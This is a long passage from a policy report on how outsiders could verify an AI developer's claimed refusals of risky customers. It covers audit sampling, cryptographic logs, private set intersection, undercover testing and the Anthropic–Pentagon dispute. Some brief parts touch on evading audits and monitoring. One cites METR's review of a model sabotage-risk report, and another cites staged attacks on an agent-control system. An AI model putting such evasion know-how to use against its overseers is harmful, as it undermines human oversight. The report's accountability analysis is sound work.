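Homewood and colleagues propose that outsiders review whether an AI company follows its own safety framework, the document describing how it will manage catastrophic risks. The reviewer would not judge whether the framework was strict enough. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews. But these frameworks mostly deal with dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Unless a developer's framework included its rules on customers, it could pass the review without the reviewer looking at any customer it had refused.

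Vague promises are difficult to audit. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each one into controls, meaning specific procedures that a reviewer can test. "We do not support mass surveillance", for example, might become three controls:

1. Before the developer supplies any security agency, a named official outside the sales team signs a review of the intended use.
2. If such a customer's usage triples within a quarter, somebody outside the sales team finds out why and records the answer.
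3. If an executive overrules the safety team, the record shows who did so and for what reason.

The reviewer would then pick cases at random and check whether staff had followed each procedure. The second control might have led Microsoft to ask questions about its Israeli customer long before the journalists did.

Homewood and colleagues describe reviews with several levels of ambition. In the cheapest version, an accounting firm reads organisation charts, board minutes and similar documents, and the company announces only that a review took place. Microsoft's first review also included interviews with dozens of employees and still missed the problem, so the cheapest version would be poor evidence about a developer's customers. In the most ambitious version, reviewers would also read internal messages, follow decisions from start to finish and examine technical records. The company would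 publish a summary and give governments and major customers more detail in confidence.

Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms highly for compliance work and handling secrets, but note that they know little about advanced AI. Specialist organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, know more about AI but are weaker in those other areas. The paper suggests combining the two kinds of reviewer. For declined deployments, though, knowledge of AI models matters less than finding out who owns a company, what a contract permits and what a customer is likely to do. An accounting firm might therefore do better to bring in specialists in sanctions or human rights than AI testers.

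Any reviewer will depend partly on what employees are willing to tell them. Homewood and colleagues write that staff may hold back because they fear retaliation, expect to gain financially from the company's success, or worry that a written record of a known danger could later support a lawsuit. The paper recommends anonymous reporting and private interviews. Microsoft's new channel accepts anonymous reports, but a Microsoft team reads them. An auditor should be able to see those reports without asking the managers the reports are about.

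Brundage, of the auditing institute AVERI, and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They stress that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | At least several months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
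| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A level 2 audit would cost less than 1% of the several hundred million dollars that Anthropic says it gave up by excluding Chinese-linked firms, so cost is a weak excuse for leaving that claim unaudited. But a level 2 auditor still assumes that the developer is not actively deceiving them, which is a large assumption if the question is whether the developer has hidden a customer.

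In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought that only level 1 was achievable immediately and that the two highest levels would need significant investment. Much of the difficulty comes from inspecting models and tracking computing power. Checking a customer list against payments is ordinary accounting work, so auditors could probably examine a developer's customers at roughly level 3 well before they could examine the whole company at that level.

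The paper also warns against auditing only a company's most visible product. A developer may have a well-controlled public chatbot but also supply a government with a customised version, or let a customer install the model in the customer's own data centre. An auditor who checked only the chatbot could reach an accurate conclusion about it and miss the riskier deployment. Such an audit would overlook an arrangement like Microsoft's separate area for Unit 8200.

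The AI audits done by the end of 2025 did not fill this gap. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first level 1 audits. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. All of these concerned models and their safeguards. Microsoft's two reviews are more relevant to which customers a company accepts, but both began with public allegations about one customer, and neither was a routine check of all its customers.

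### Which files the auditor should open

An auditor can test a list of refusals with a fairly small sample. Suppose a developer reports 40 refusals and has invented 10 of them. If the auditor picks 10 at random and traces each one back to the customer, the chance of finding at least one invented refusal is about 96%. A developer that invents only one or two is more likely to go undetected, but it gains little, because reporting 40 refusals is hardly more impressive than reporting 38.

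This check can't reveal omitted acceptances, so the auditor needs to sample the accepted customers too, though a simple random sample is a poor way to find the omissions. Comparing the files of accepted and refused customers also shows whether the developer treats similar requests alike.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 customers and the auditor opens 300 files at random without finding a violation. If 1% of customers were in violation, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The true rate is therefore probably under 1%, but there could still be nearly 1,000 customers in violation.

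Now suppose that exactly five of the 100,000 are prohibited customers. Each has a 0.3% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.003)⁵ ≈ 1.5%

A developer could supply all five risky customers and still pass this audit nearly every year. The auditor would have to open about 45,000 files to raise the chance of finding at least one of them to 95%.

The auditor can do much better by concentrating on the riskiest accounts. If all five prohibited customers are among the 500 riskiest and the auditor opens 300 of those files, the chance of missing every one is:

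200/500 × 199/499 × 198/498 × 197/497 × 196/496 ≈ 1%

Opening the same 300 files now gives the auditor a 99% chance of finding at least one prohibited customer, but only if all five are on the list of 500. If only one is, the chance falls to 60%, and if none is, the auditor will find nothing even if they open all 500 files. A developer that wanted to hide a customer would therefore try to influence the list.

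The auditor should write the criteria for which customers to review and apply them to records that the safety team does not control. The resulting list might include security agencies and their contractors, resellers, customers with relaxed safeguards, accounts whose use has suddenly grown, and anyone the developer once refused and later admitted. It should cover the whole year, so that the developer can't keep a customer off it by ending the contract just before the audit. The auditor can also compare the customer list with the revenue in the company's audited accounts. If the listed customers paid $900 million and the accounts show $950 million, the other $50 million needs an explanation. Free trials and donated access leave no invoices, so the auditor would have to look for them in server records.

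The auditor should also open perhaps a hundred files chosen at random from outside the list. A sample this small would probably miss a few hidden customers, but finding even one defence contractor that should have been among the 500 would show that the list is unreliable.

All these calculations assume that the auditor can recognise a prohibited customer from its file. Microsoft's first reviewers looked specifically at Israel's defence ministry, which would have been near the top of any sensible risk list, and found no violation. If an auditor recognises a violation in only one prohibited customer's file out of ten, the chance of catching at least one of the five falls from 99% to about 27%. Opening all 500 files would raise it only to 41%. The auditor would then learn more by examining fewer customers more closely, comparing each contract with actual usage and talking to former employees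 and to journalists who have investigated the customer.

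## Can cryptographic records prove that a refusal happened?

If somebody changes an acceptance to a refusal in a developer's records in December, the file may look consistent to an auditor who arrives in January. Cryptography can expose such changes. The developer publishes a short code when it makes each decision, and if anyone later alters the record of that decision, the record will no longer match the code. Websites already depend on this method, and in 2026 an engineer proposed using it for refusals by AI systems.

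### Fixing a record without showing it

A *hash function* turns any file into a short code, called its hash. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash. Anyone can calculate the hash from the file, but with a good function nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

If a developer published the hash of each refused customer's name, a journalist could still identify refused customers by hashing every name in a national company register, perhaps five million of them, and looking for matches. A laptop could do this in seconds. The developer can prevent it by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

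The result is a *cryptographic commitment*, a short code that fixes a hidden record. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a commitment as "hiding", because the code reveals nothing about the record, and "binding", because the developer can later publish the record and the random number but can't pass off a different record as the original.

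Commitments alone don't stop a developer from preparing two conflicting records. On the same day, it could commit to one record in which it refused a customer and another in which it accepted them, then reveal whichever suited it. Outsiders therefore need a single official list on which everyone sees the same entries.

### How public logs protect websites

The best-known list of this kind is Certificate Transparency. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, which it gets from a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 someone hacked the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Engineers responded by creating public logs, so that website owners could find certificates they had never asked for. The Certificate Transparency project describes the process roughly as follows:

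1. A website owner asks an authority for a certificate.
2. The authority sends a preliminary version to several public logs.
3. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours.
4. The authority attaches these timestamps to the final certificate.
5. The browser checks for the timestamps when somebody visits the site. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
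6. Monitoring services search the logs and warn owners about certificates they didn't expect.

The logs are append-only, so the operator can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without detection. They use a *Merkle tree* to do this. In a log with four entries, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together. Hashing those two results together gives a single hash, the root, which would change if any entry changed. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. Anyone with entry 3 can use these to recompute the root and compare it with the published one. The proof needs two hashes for four entries, ten for 1,000 and 20 for a million.

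An operator can also prove that it has only added entries to a log. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an example in which a log grows from four entries to seven. The old tree becomes the left half of the new one, so the operator supplies one more hash, covering entries 5 to 7. If the old root and this hash combine to give the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

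A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. Laurie and colleagues therefore treat each log as a third party that its users must trust. Readers can reduce the risk by comparing the roots they received, which is easier if the operator also gives each root to several independent organisations.

Certificate authorities log their certificates mainly because popular browsers reject unlogged ones. Site owners face no similar pressure to check the logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates over 18 months for the address of a Cloudflare directory service, without Cloudflare's permission, and that all twelve were in the public logs. Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders. It runs a monitoring service that alerts site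 owners to unauthorized certificates, but the alerts didn't cover numerical addresses, and Cloudflare received too many alerts about its own sites to review by hand.

Fina said the certificates were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. But Cloudflare called the discovery "a lucky one", because most programs that use such directory services, unlike browsers, don't require certificates to be logged. A log of AI customers would start with the same weakness, since an AI model works just as well for a customer who isn't in the log.

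### A proposal for logging AI refusals

In January 2026 people used Grok, xAI's AI system, to produce sexualised images of real people. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs* (Kamimura, 2026) reports that Grok produced about 4.4 million images in nine days, and that outside analysts judged at least 41% of them to be sexualised. xAI said its moderation was working, but nobody outside the company could check.

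Kamimura, of the VeritasChain Standards Organization in Japan, submitted a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It would work like this:

1. The AI system logs an "attempt" before any safety check begins. The entry contains a hash of the user's prompt instead of the prompt itself.
2. The system then logs exactly one outcome for that attempt, which can be a generation, a refusal or an error.
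3. An independent log service records both entries and returns a receipt for each.
4. An auditor checks the sum:

attempts = generations + refusals + errors

In Kamimura's example, 145,000 attempts led to 140,000 generations, 4,500 refusals and 500 errors. If there are more attempts than outcomes, the company may be hiding results or some requests may be unfinished, while extra outcomes may mean it invented refusals. The system has to log each attempt before the outcome is known because otherwise the company could log only the requests it refused.

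Kamimura replaced the January draft on 2 August 2026, the day it was due to expire, and posted another version on 24 October that expires on 27 April 2027. The draft is still one person's proposal, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The October version, *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), reports no known use by anyone else. VeritasChain has published a demonstration program, but nobody has assessed it against the draft. By October, no court, regulator or auditor was known to have accepted any of the resulting evidence packs, which Kamimura had described in January as "court-admissible".

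In an earlier version, Kamimura wrote that logging attempts first "prevents" selective logging, but now claims only that it makes some of it detectable. The auditor can find an attempt with no outcome, but not a request that the system never logged. The sum also still balances if an attempt is deleted together with its outcome, although an earlier root would expose the deletion.

The proposal rests on a general IETF standard for public logs, which has the same limits. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, note that registering a statement proves who made it, not that it is true. A company can also register some statements and withhold others. Their remedy is for readers to reject any statement that has no receipt. This works for a false claim of refusal, because the developer wants people to believe it,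 but not for a secret sale, because there is no statement to reject.

### The same sum for customers

The draft covers requests for content, so its refusals are blocked prompts rather than declined deployments. A developer can adapt the method to customers by logging each application for access and recording its outcome as "accepted", "refused" or "withdrawn". Suppose a developer receives 1,000 applications in a year, accepts 940 and refuses 50, while 10 applicants withdraw. The table shows what the log would contain if the developer were honest, and if it cheated in each of three ways.

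| What the developer does | Applications | Accepted | Refused | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs everything honestly | 1,000 | 940 | 50 | 10 |
| Makes one more deal without logging it | 1,000 | 940 | 50 | 10 |
| Invents 500 applicants and refuses them | 1,500 | 940 | 550 | 10 |
| Later rewrites an acceptance as a refusal | 1,000 | 939 | 51 | 10 |

The sum balances in every row. The log exposes the rewritten acceptance, since anyone who kept the earlier root can see that an old entry has changed. It doesn't expose the secret deal, so that case looks exactly like the honest one. It also doesn't expose the invented applicants, who raise the refusal rate from 5% to 37%. An append-only log therefore prevents a developer from changing old entries without detection, but not from omitting acceptances or recording fabricated refusals.

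Logging the attempt first is also harder with customers than with prompts. A prompt reaches a server at a definite moment, but a large contract may begin with a conversation at a conference. A salesperson could spend weeks finding out what a security agency wants and submit an application only once the deal looked presentable. The developer would need to define in advance when an attempt begins, as with the definition of a request in the specimen table above.

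The timing of an entry can reveal something even when its contents are hidden. Frankle and colleagues, who designed a log for secret court orders, point out that in a quiet district, news that a judge has approved surveillance could alert criminals. Similarly, if an entry appeared the day after a minister visited the developer, people would guess that the two were connected. The developer could obscure the timing by adding entries in monthly batches, but it would then have up to a month to change them.

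### Receipts, identity checks and bills

Giving each applicant a signed receipt would help with some of these problems. The applicant could use it to find their own entry in the log and confirm the outcome, without seeing anyone else's. A refused firm could also prove to a journalist or regulator that it had applied and been turned down. Kamimura's January draft includes similar receipts for users whose prompts the system refuses. A receipt with no matching log entry would be evidence against the developer.

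But receipts only work if people have a reason to use them. In the court system that Frankle and colleagues studied, the police send orders to technology companies, and each side can report the other for logging something false. If both want to hide what they are doing, they can log nothing. Likewise, if a developer and a surveillance customer both want secrecy, the developer doesn't have to issue a receipt and the customer won't ask for one.

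Frankle and colleagues rely on judges to break this kind of collusion. They assume that courts record their orders honestly, and that a judge will ask for the log entries when the police use the data as evidence. No judge approves an AI developer's contracts, so somebody else would have to supply an independent record.

Identity checks make it more expensive to invent applicants. Certificate logs limit junk entries by accepting only certificates that trace back to an approved authority. A log of AI customers could similarly require a bank or company registry to confirm each applicant's identity. Registration alone would be a weak barrier. If setting up a shell company cost $100, a developer could create 500 applicants for $50,000. Requiring two years of filed accounts would be a better test, though it would also exclude real start-ups. The developer could also pay genuine firms to apply and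 be refused, so outsiders must trust whoever checks identities to confirm that each applicant is a plausible buyer as well as a real company.

An auditor can find the secret deal by matching the log against billing records, because the bank's records would show payments from 941 customers instead of 940. But a customer can pay through a reseller or a parent company, or give the developer something other than money, such as computing capacity or a share in a joint venture. Cloud companies that host the developer's models have their own records of how much computing they supplied, which would help to find these customers. The auditor would still have to trust the bank and the cloud company, but neither has as much reason as the developer to hide a particular customer.

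### Checking a watchlist without opening the customer list

Suppose a regulator has a list of 500 firms that it suspects of helping to repress dissidents, and wants to know whether any of them are among a developer's 100,000 customers. The developer doesn't want to hand over its customer list, and the regulator doesn't want to reveal whom it suspects. *Private set intersection* lets them find the names that appear on both lists while keeping the rest hidden.

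One common version relies on the fact that (*x*^*a*)^*b* equals (*x*^*b*)^*a*. The developer chooses a secret number *a*, and the regulator chooses a secret number *b*. Both use the same method to turn each name into a number *x*.

1. The developer raises each customer's number to the power *a* and sends the results to the regulator, which raises them to the power *b*.
2. The regulator raises each number on its watchlist to the power *b* and sends the results to the developer, which raises them to the power *a* and returns them.
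3. The regulator compares the two lists. A firm on both has the same final number, whichever power came first.

Both sides hide the original numbers by keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number. For example, the prime might be 23, a firm's number 5, the developer's secret power 3 and the regulator's 4. If the developer goes first, 5³ leaves a remainder of 10, and 10⁴ then leaves 18. If the regulator goes first, 5⁴ leaves 4, and 4³ then also leaves 18. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secret powers. The regulator learns which firms matched if the developer returns the watchlist in its original order, but only how many matched if the developer shuffles it first.

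The method requires a good deal of trust:

- *The developer's list has to be complete.* A developer that leaves out one customer gets a clean result for that customer. The regulator could add a few firms that it knows to be customers, to check that the system finds them, but a developer that removed only its most embarrassing client would pass.
- *The names have to match exactly.* "Falcon Systems Ltd" and "Falcon Systems Limited" produce unrelated numbers. Official company codes solve that problem, but a new subsidiary has its own code and wouldn't match its parent.
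- *The regulator has to use a genuine watchlist.* If it entered every firm in the country's company register, it would learn the identity of every customer on that register. A limit of 500 names, or approval of the list by a court, would reduce this risk.

Two developers could use the same method to find firms that one had refused and the other had accepted, without learning anything about each other's remaining customers. This would remove one objection to sharing warnings, although competition lawyers would still need to approve the exchange.

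### Proving that a name is absent

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It also guarantees that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement and that a cheat can't convince them of a false one.

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular firm isn't a customer. It would sort its customers by official company code, put them in a Merkle tree and publish the root. If codes 417 and 502 are next to each other in the tree, no customer can have code 450. Showing those two entries would prove this but reveal two other customers. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can instead show that two neighbouring entries exist with 450 between them, without revealing what they are. It can also prove that the whole list is in order, so that it can't hide code 450 somewhere else.

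Unlike private set intersection, this requires the regulator to say whom it is asking about. The proof makes it mathematically certain that firm 450 is not on the list covered by the root, but the public still has to take the developer's word that the list includes every customer. Some proof systems also rely on their creators to destroy secret numbers generated during set-up, because anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs.

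Zero-knowledge proofs can also help show that a developer treats similar applicants alike. The talk abstract *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes logs that can prove every automated decision followed the same policy. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, by Goldwasser and Park, goes further with a design that would let the public check secret records against rules that are also secret, and would prevent anyone from backdating an entry.

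An AI developer that excludes firms with more than 50% Chinese ownership could commit cryptographically to each applicant's ownership figure, then prove that it had refused every applicant above the limit and none below it on ownership grounds. This wouldn't reveal any applicant's name or figure. But the proof wouldn't show that the figures were accurate, so a developer could admit a forbidden customer by recording a 60% stake as 40%. For a rule that requires human judgement, such as "no customers likely to spy on journalists", the developer could prove only that the right official had signed the decision.

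Frankle and colleagues mention a case in which checking signatures would have been enough. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. The researchers' design would have required the prosecutor to prove that each request matched an order a judge had already logged, and no such order existed.

### Hardware that vouches for its software

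AI developers could use a version of the browser rule that makes certificate logs work. A developer could route all use of its models through a gateway, a program that rejects any account without a receipt showing that it is in the log. Outsiders would need to know that the gateway was really running, which hardware attestation is meant to show.

In *hardware attestation*, a chip hashes the software on a server, then signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider compares the hash with that of a program that experts have inspected. If the hashes match and the signature is genuine, the server was running the inspected program when the chip hashed it.

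Attestation could also strengthen evidence from tests. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) proposes signed records of staged attacks that a system controlling AI agents has refused. Each record includes details derived from a fresh random code, so the company can't present an old test as a new one. But Sabey acknowledges that the record doesn't show which version of the system faced the attacks, so a company could test a strict version and sell a lax one. Attestation could address this by tying the test to the software that customers use.

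Outsiders would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the experts who inspected the gateway, and the secrecy of the built-in key. The key's secrecy is a serious concern because the developer or its cloud supplier owns the machines. In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract such keys from Intel chips with cheap equipment. Attestation therefore protects the public from the company less well than it protects the company from outside hackers.

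A larger problem is that attestation covers only the machines that take part. A developer might run its gateway on 10,000 attested servers and give a secret customer a copy of the model on 50 others. Kamimura likewise writes that attestation alone doesn't establish that a system logged every request. Ruling out such a secret copy would require accounting for every copy of the model, including those on customers' premises and on classified networks.

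### What crypto exchanges proved about their reserves

Cryptocurrency exchanges have tried to reassure the public with valid proofs about lists that might be incomplete. In November 2022 the exchange FTX collapsed after sending customers' deposits to its sister trading firm, Alameda Research. Rival exchanges rushed to publish "proofs of reserves", which were supposed to show that they still held their customers' money.

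In a typical proof, the exchange first shows that it controls certain digital wallets, whose contents anyone can look up. It then puts every customer's balance in a Merkle tree that also adds up the balances, so the root commits the exchange to the total it owes. Each customer can check that their balance is included. If the wallets contain at least as much as the total, the exchange appears to be solvent.

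Suppose an exchange holds $1.1 billion and owes $1 billion to customers and $300 million to a bank. It owes $1.3 billion in total, so it is insolvent. But its tree includes only debts to customers, so it seems to have 10% more than it needs. Every signature and hash is valid, and every customer who checks will find the right balance. The exchange could even have borrowed the money to fill its wallets on the day of the proof.

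A badly designed tree can also understate what an exchange owes by including negative balances. FTX had let Alameda's account run up a huge negative balance. If an exchange owed ordinary customers $10 billion and included an insider's account at minus $8 billion, the total would come to only $2 billion. Later designs use zero-knowledge proofs to show that no balance is negative, but these proofs would not reveal the missing bank loan.

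Outside accountants didn't solve the problem. The accounting firm Mazars checked the bitcoin holdings of Binance, the largest crypto exchange, in December 2022. Later that month, Mazars stopped doing such work for all crypto companies, citing concerns about how the public understood the reports. In March 2023, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board warned investors that proofs of reserves are not audits and may not show an exchange's debts or whether it borrowed the assets.

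An exchange that leaves out customers risks complaints. If 2% of customers check their entries and the exchange omits 100 customers at random, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will notice. If it omits only ten large accounts, the chance falls to 18%. The risk is much lower than either of these for an AI developer that omits a surveillance customer, because being left out of the log gives that customer the secrecy it wanted, whereas a depositor left out of the exchange's tree may lose their savings.

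## Can outsiders check refusals without the developer's help?

Audits and cryptographic logs depend on records that the developer keeps, but outsiders can also gather their own evidence. They can pose as a risky customer and see whether the developer accepts them, listen to the customer it says it refused, or search published government contracts.

### Undercover applications

The largest undercover test of refusals concerned firms that set up shell companies. A shell company has no real business, and criminals can use one to hide who owns money or property. International rules require that the authorities be able to find the real owner, so in practice the firm forming the company must ask for identity documents. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms asked for them. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to 3,773 firms in 182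 countries, usually asking what a company would cost and which documents the firm needed.

The researchers randomly chose which version of the email each firm received, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the consultant's profile. In the control version, he lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden. In one risky version, he lived in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and advised on government procurement. In another, he came from a country such as Lebanon or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a combination meant to suggest terrorist financing. The table shows results from the main international sample.

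| Customer | Emails | Firm offered a company without any documents | Firm refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 8.7% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

The other firms asked for some identification. Firms refused the suspicious customers no more often than the ordinary one, so counting refusals would not have shown whether a firm was screening for risk.

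Silence could have been a polite way of refusing. To check, the researchers sent a harmless message to the firms that had never replied, asking whether they were still in business. About nine in ten ignored this message too. Most of the silence was therefore unrelated to risk, although risk probably explains the extra 13 percentage points of silence for the terrorism profile. Anyone testing an AI developer would need a similar control, because a sales team that ignores all small customers would otherwise look strict about risk.

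Findley and colleagues also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach before one offered an untraceable company. It was 12 in the international sample. Tax havens did better than rich countries, with a count of 25.2 against 7.8. The same measure would be useful for AI. If a developer wrongly accepts 10% of prohibited applications, a persistent applicant will be accepted after ten attempts on average. At 1% it would take a hundred attempts, which an intelligence agency could probably manage if each one required only a new email address.

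*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020–21, after many governments had tightened their rules. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5% of approaches, but offers to provide a company without requiring any documents also rose, from 8.7% to 10%. The changes were small and the two lists of firms differed, so the results don't prove that matters got worse. But anyone who looked only at refusals would have thought that firms had become stricter.

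### Paired tests

Investigators of housing discrimination use paired tests, in which two people who are alike except for one characteristic ask about the same home. The US housing department has released four such national studies since 1977. The latest involved 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas, according to The Habitat Group's *Study Finds Decline in Blatant Discrimination While Unequal Treatment Persists* (2013). Agents rarely denied Black, Asian or Hispanic testers an appointment but showed them fewer homes.

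A smaller HUD pilot used 2,009 paired tests in Dallas, Los Angeles and Washington. Landlords and agents told gay men about one fewer available rental for every 4.2 tests than they told heterosexual men. A single applicant could not have noticed a difference that small.

Paired tests could help establish why an AI developer refused a customer. The developer's files may not make the reason clear if, for example, the customer also had poor credit. In a paired test, two applicants might have the same size, budget and country, but one would want to count shoppers on camera and the other to identify protesters. If the developer repeatedly accepted the first kind and refused the second, the intended use would almost certainly be the reason. Other pairs could compare a large surveillance firm with a small one, to see whether the developer makes exceptions for valuable customers. Testers should also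 record what happens after a refusal, since a salesperson might refer the applicant to a reseller that asks fewer questions.

### How many applications a test needs

Suppose a developer wrongly accepts a share *p* of prohibited applicants. If the tests are independent, the chance that *n* of them catch at least one wrong acceptance is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the error rate *p* is 10%, 30 tests have about a 96% chance of catching at least one error. If *p* is 1%, that chance falls to 26%, and the testers need about 300 tests for a 95% chance. Thirty refusals in a row are therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 10%, but they don't show that it is below 1%.

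Thirty nearly identical applications may all go to the same employee or trigger the same automatic rule, and testers would then learn little more than they would from one. They should vary the country, the business and the wording.

Running enough tests is harder with AI developers than it was with shell companies. Findley and colleagues could send a couple of emails to each of thousands of firms. Only a few developers build the most powerful models, so testers would have to send hundreds of applications to the same company. Three hundred convincing applicants might need 300 registered businesses, each with a website and a means of payment.

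The developer may spot some of the tests. To avoid detection, the shell company researchers waited at least three months between approaches to the same firm, disguised where their emails came from and added spelling mistakes to some. An AI developer can check identity documents and use its own models to look for similarities between applications. If it recognises half the tests and refuses all of those, a true error rate of 10% will look like 5%, and the chance that 30 tests catch at least one error will fall to about 79%.

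An undercover test usually ends before the sale is complete. Findley and colleagues never bought a company. When a firm replied, they thanked it and said that they no longer needed one. An AI developer might open an account for a risky applicant and close it a week later after seeing how the applicant used the model, so a tester who left on the first day would wrongly record an acceptance. To find out whether the developer would close the account, the tester would have to keep using it and attempt something forbidden.

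Testers also can't imitate a large government deal. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for top-secret work, and their later negotiations included a meeting with the defence secretary. That much contact would expose a fake ministry. Undercover tests work best for online sign-ups and sales to small businesses, but many of the most dangerous customers are governments.

Outsiders can check a developer's published figures against the refusals that testers collect. If testers know of 20 refusals in a category and the developer reports 12 for the same period, the developer's record is incomplete. An auditor would want to know what else was missing, though the gap doesn't show that the developer hid an acceptance.

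### Legal protection for testers

An undercover tester who applies under a false name will probably break the developer's terms of service. The developer could close the account, ban the tester's organisation or sue for breach of contract. Forged documents could also lead to prosecution. Findley and colleagues avoided this risk by asking firms only for offers, because signing legal papers in a false name would have been a crime. A university ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers estimated that each reply took a firm three to five minutes.

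Housing testers in the United States have firmer rights. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a tester could sue an agent who lied about which homes were available, even if the tester never intended to rent one. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington ruled that researchers who planned to create fake profiles on job websites to look for discrimination would not violate the main federal law against hacking just by breaking the websites' terms. But neither ruling stops an AI developer from closing a tester's account or suing for breach of contract.

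Testers would need a promise from developers, or a law, that protects them from bans and lawsuits if they follow agreed rules. They could register their plans with an independent body that keeps the plans secret from the developer. The rules might allow false names and invented businesses, but forbid testers from using the model to harm anyone. Testers would also need the right to publish what they found. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar "safe harbor" for researchers who probe AI models for dangerous behaviour. Developers could extend it to researchers who test their sales teams.

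Government investigators could also run the tests. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for the US Congress, reported that its staff had used a bogus company to obtain a genuine licence for radioactive materials. They also applied to the state of Maryland, but withdrew when officials there said they would visit the site. Site visits are a good defence against undercover testers as well as fake customers, so a developer that visits its riskiest applicants would be hard to test.

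### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

The refused customer can sometimes confirm the refusal, without outsiders having to go undercover. The best example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which has produced emails, sworn statements and rulings from two federal courts.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon told Anthropic that autumn to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for military work already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic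 agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two.

Amodei gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made possible surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei to accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He threatened otherwise to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, or to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later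 Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

The government argued that Anthropic was trying to control the military's operational decisions, and Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power" over them. Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic replied that it could not access or alter a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government gave the California court no evidence that it could.

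The government's argument is stronger in a less technical form. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote for the America First Policy Institute that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. An officer planning an operation would want to know in advance whether a supplier might object. But that is a reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

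### What the executives said it would cost

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and three executives estimated the damage in sworn statements. The Standard published a list of their figures, compiled by Reuters.

| Executive | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Krishna Rao, chief financial officer | Total 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars", with hundreds of millions at risk from Pentagon work alone |
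| Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector | An immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts |
| Paul Smith, chief commercial officer | More than $100 million in expected revenue lost when one partner switched to a rival's model, and talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million disrupted |

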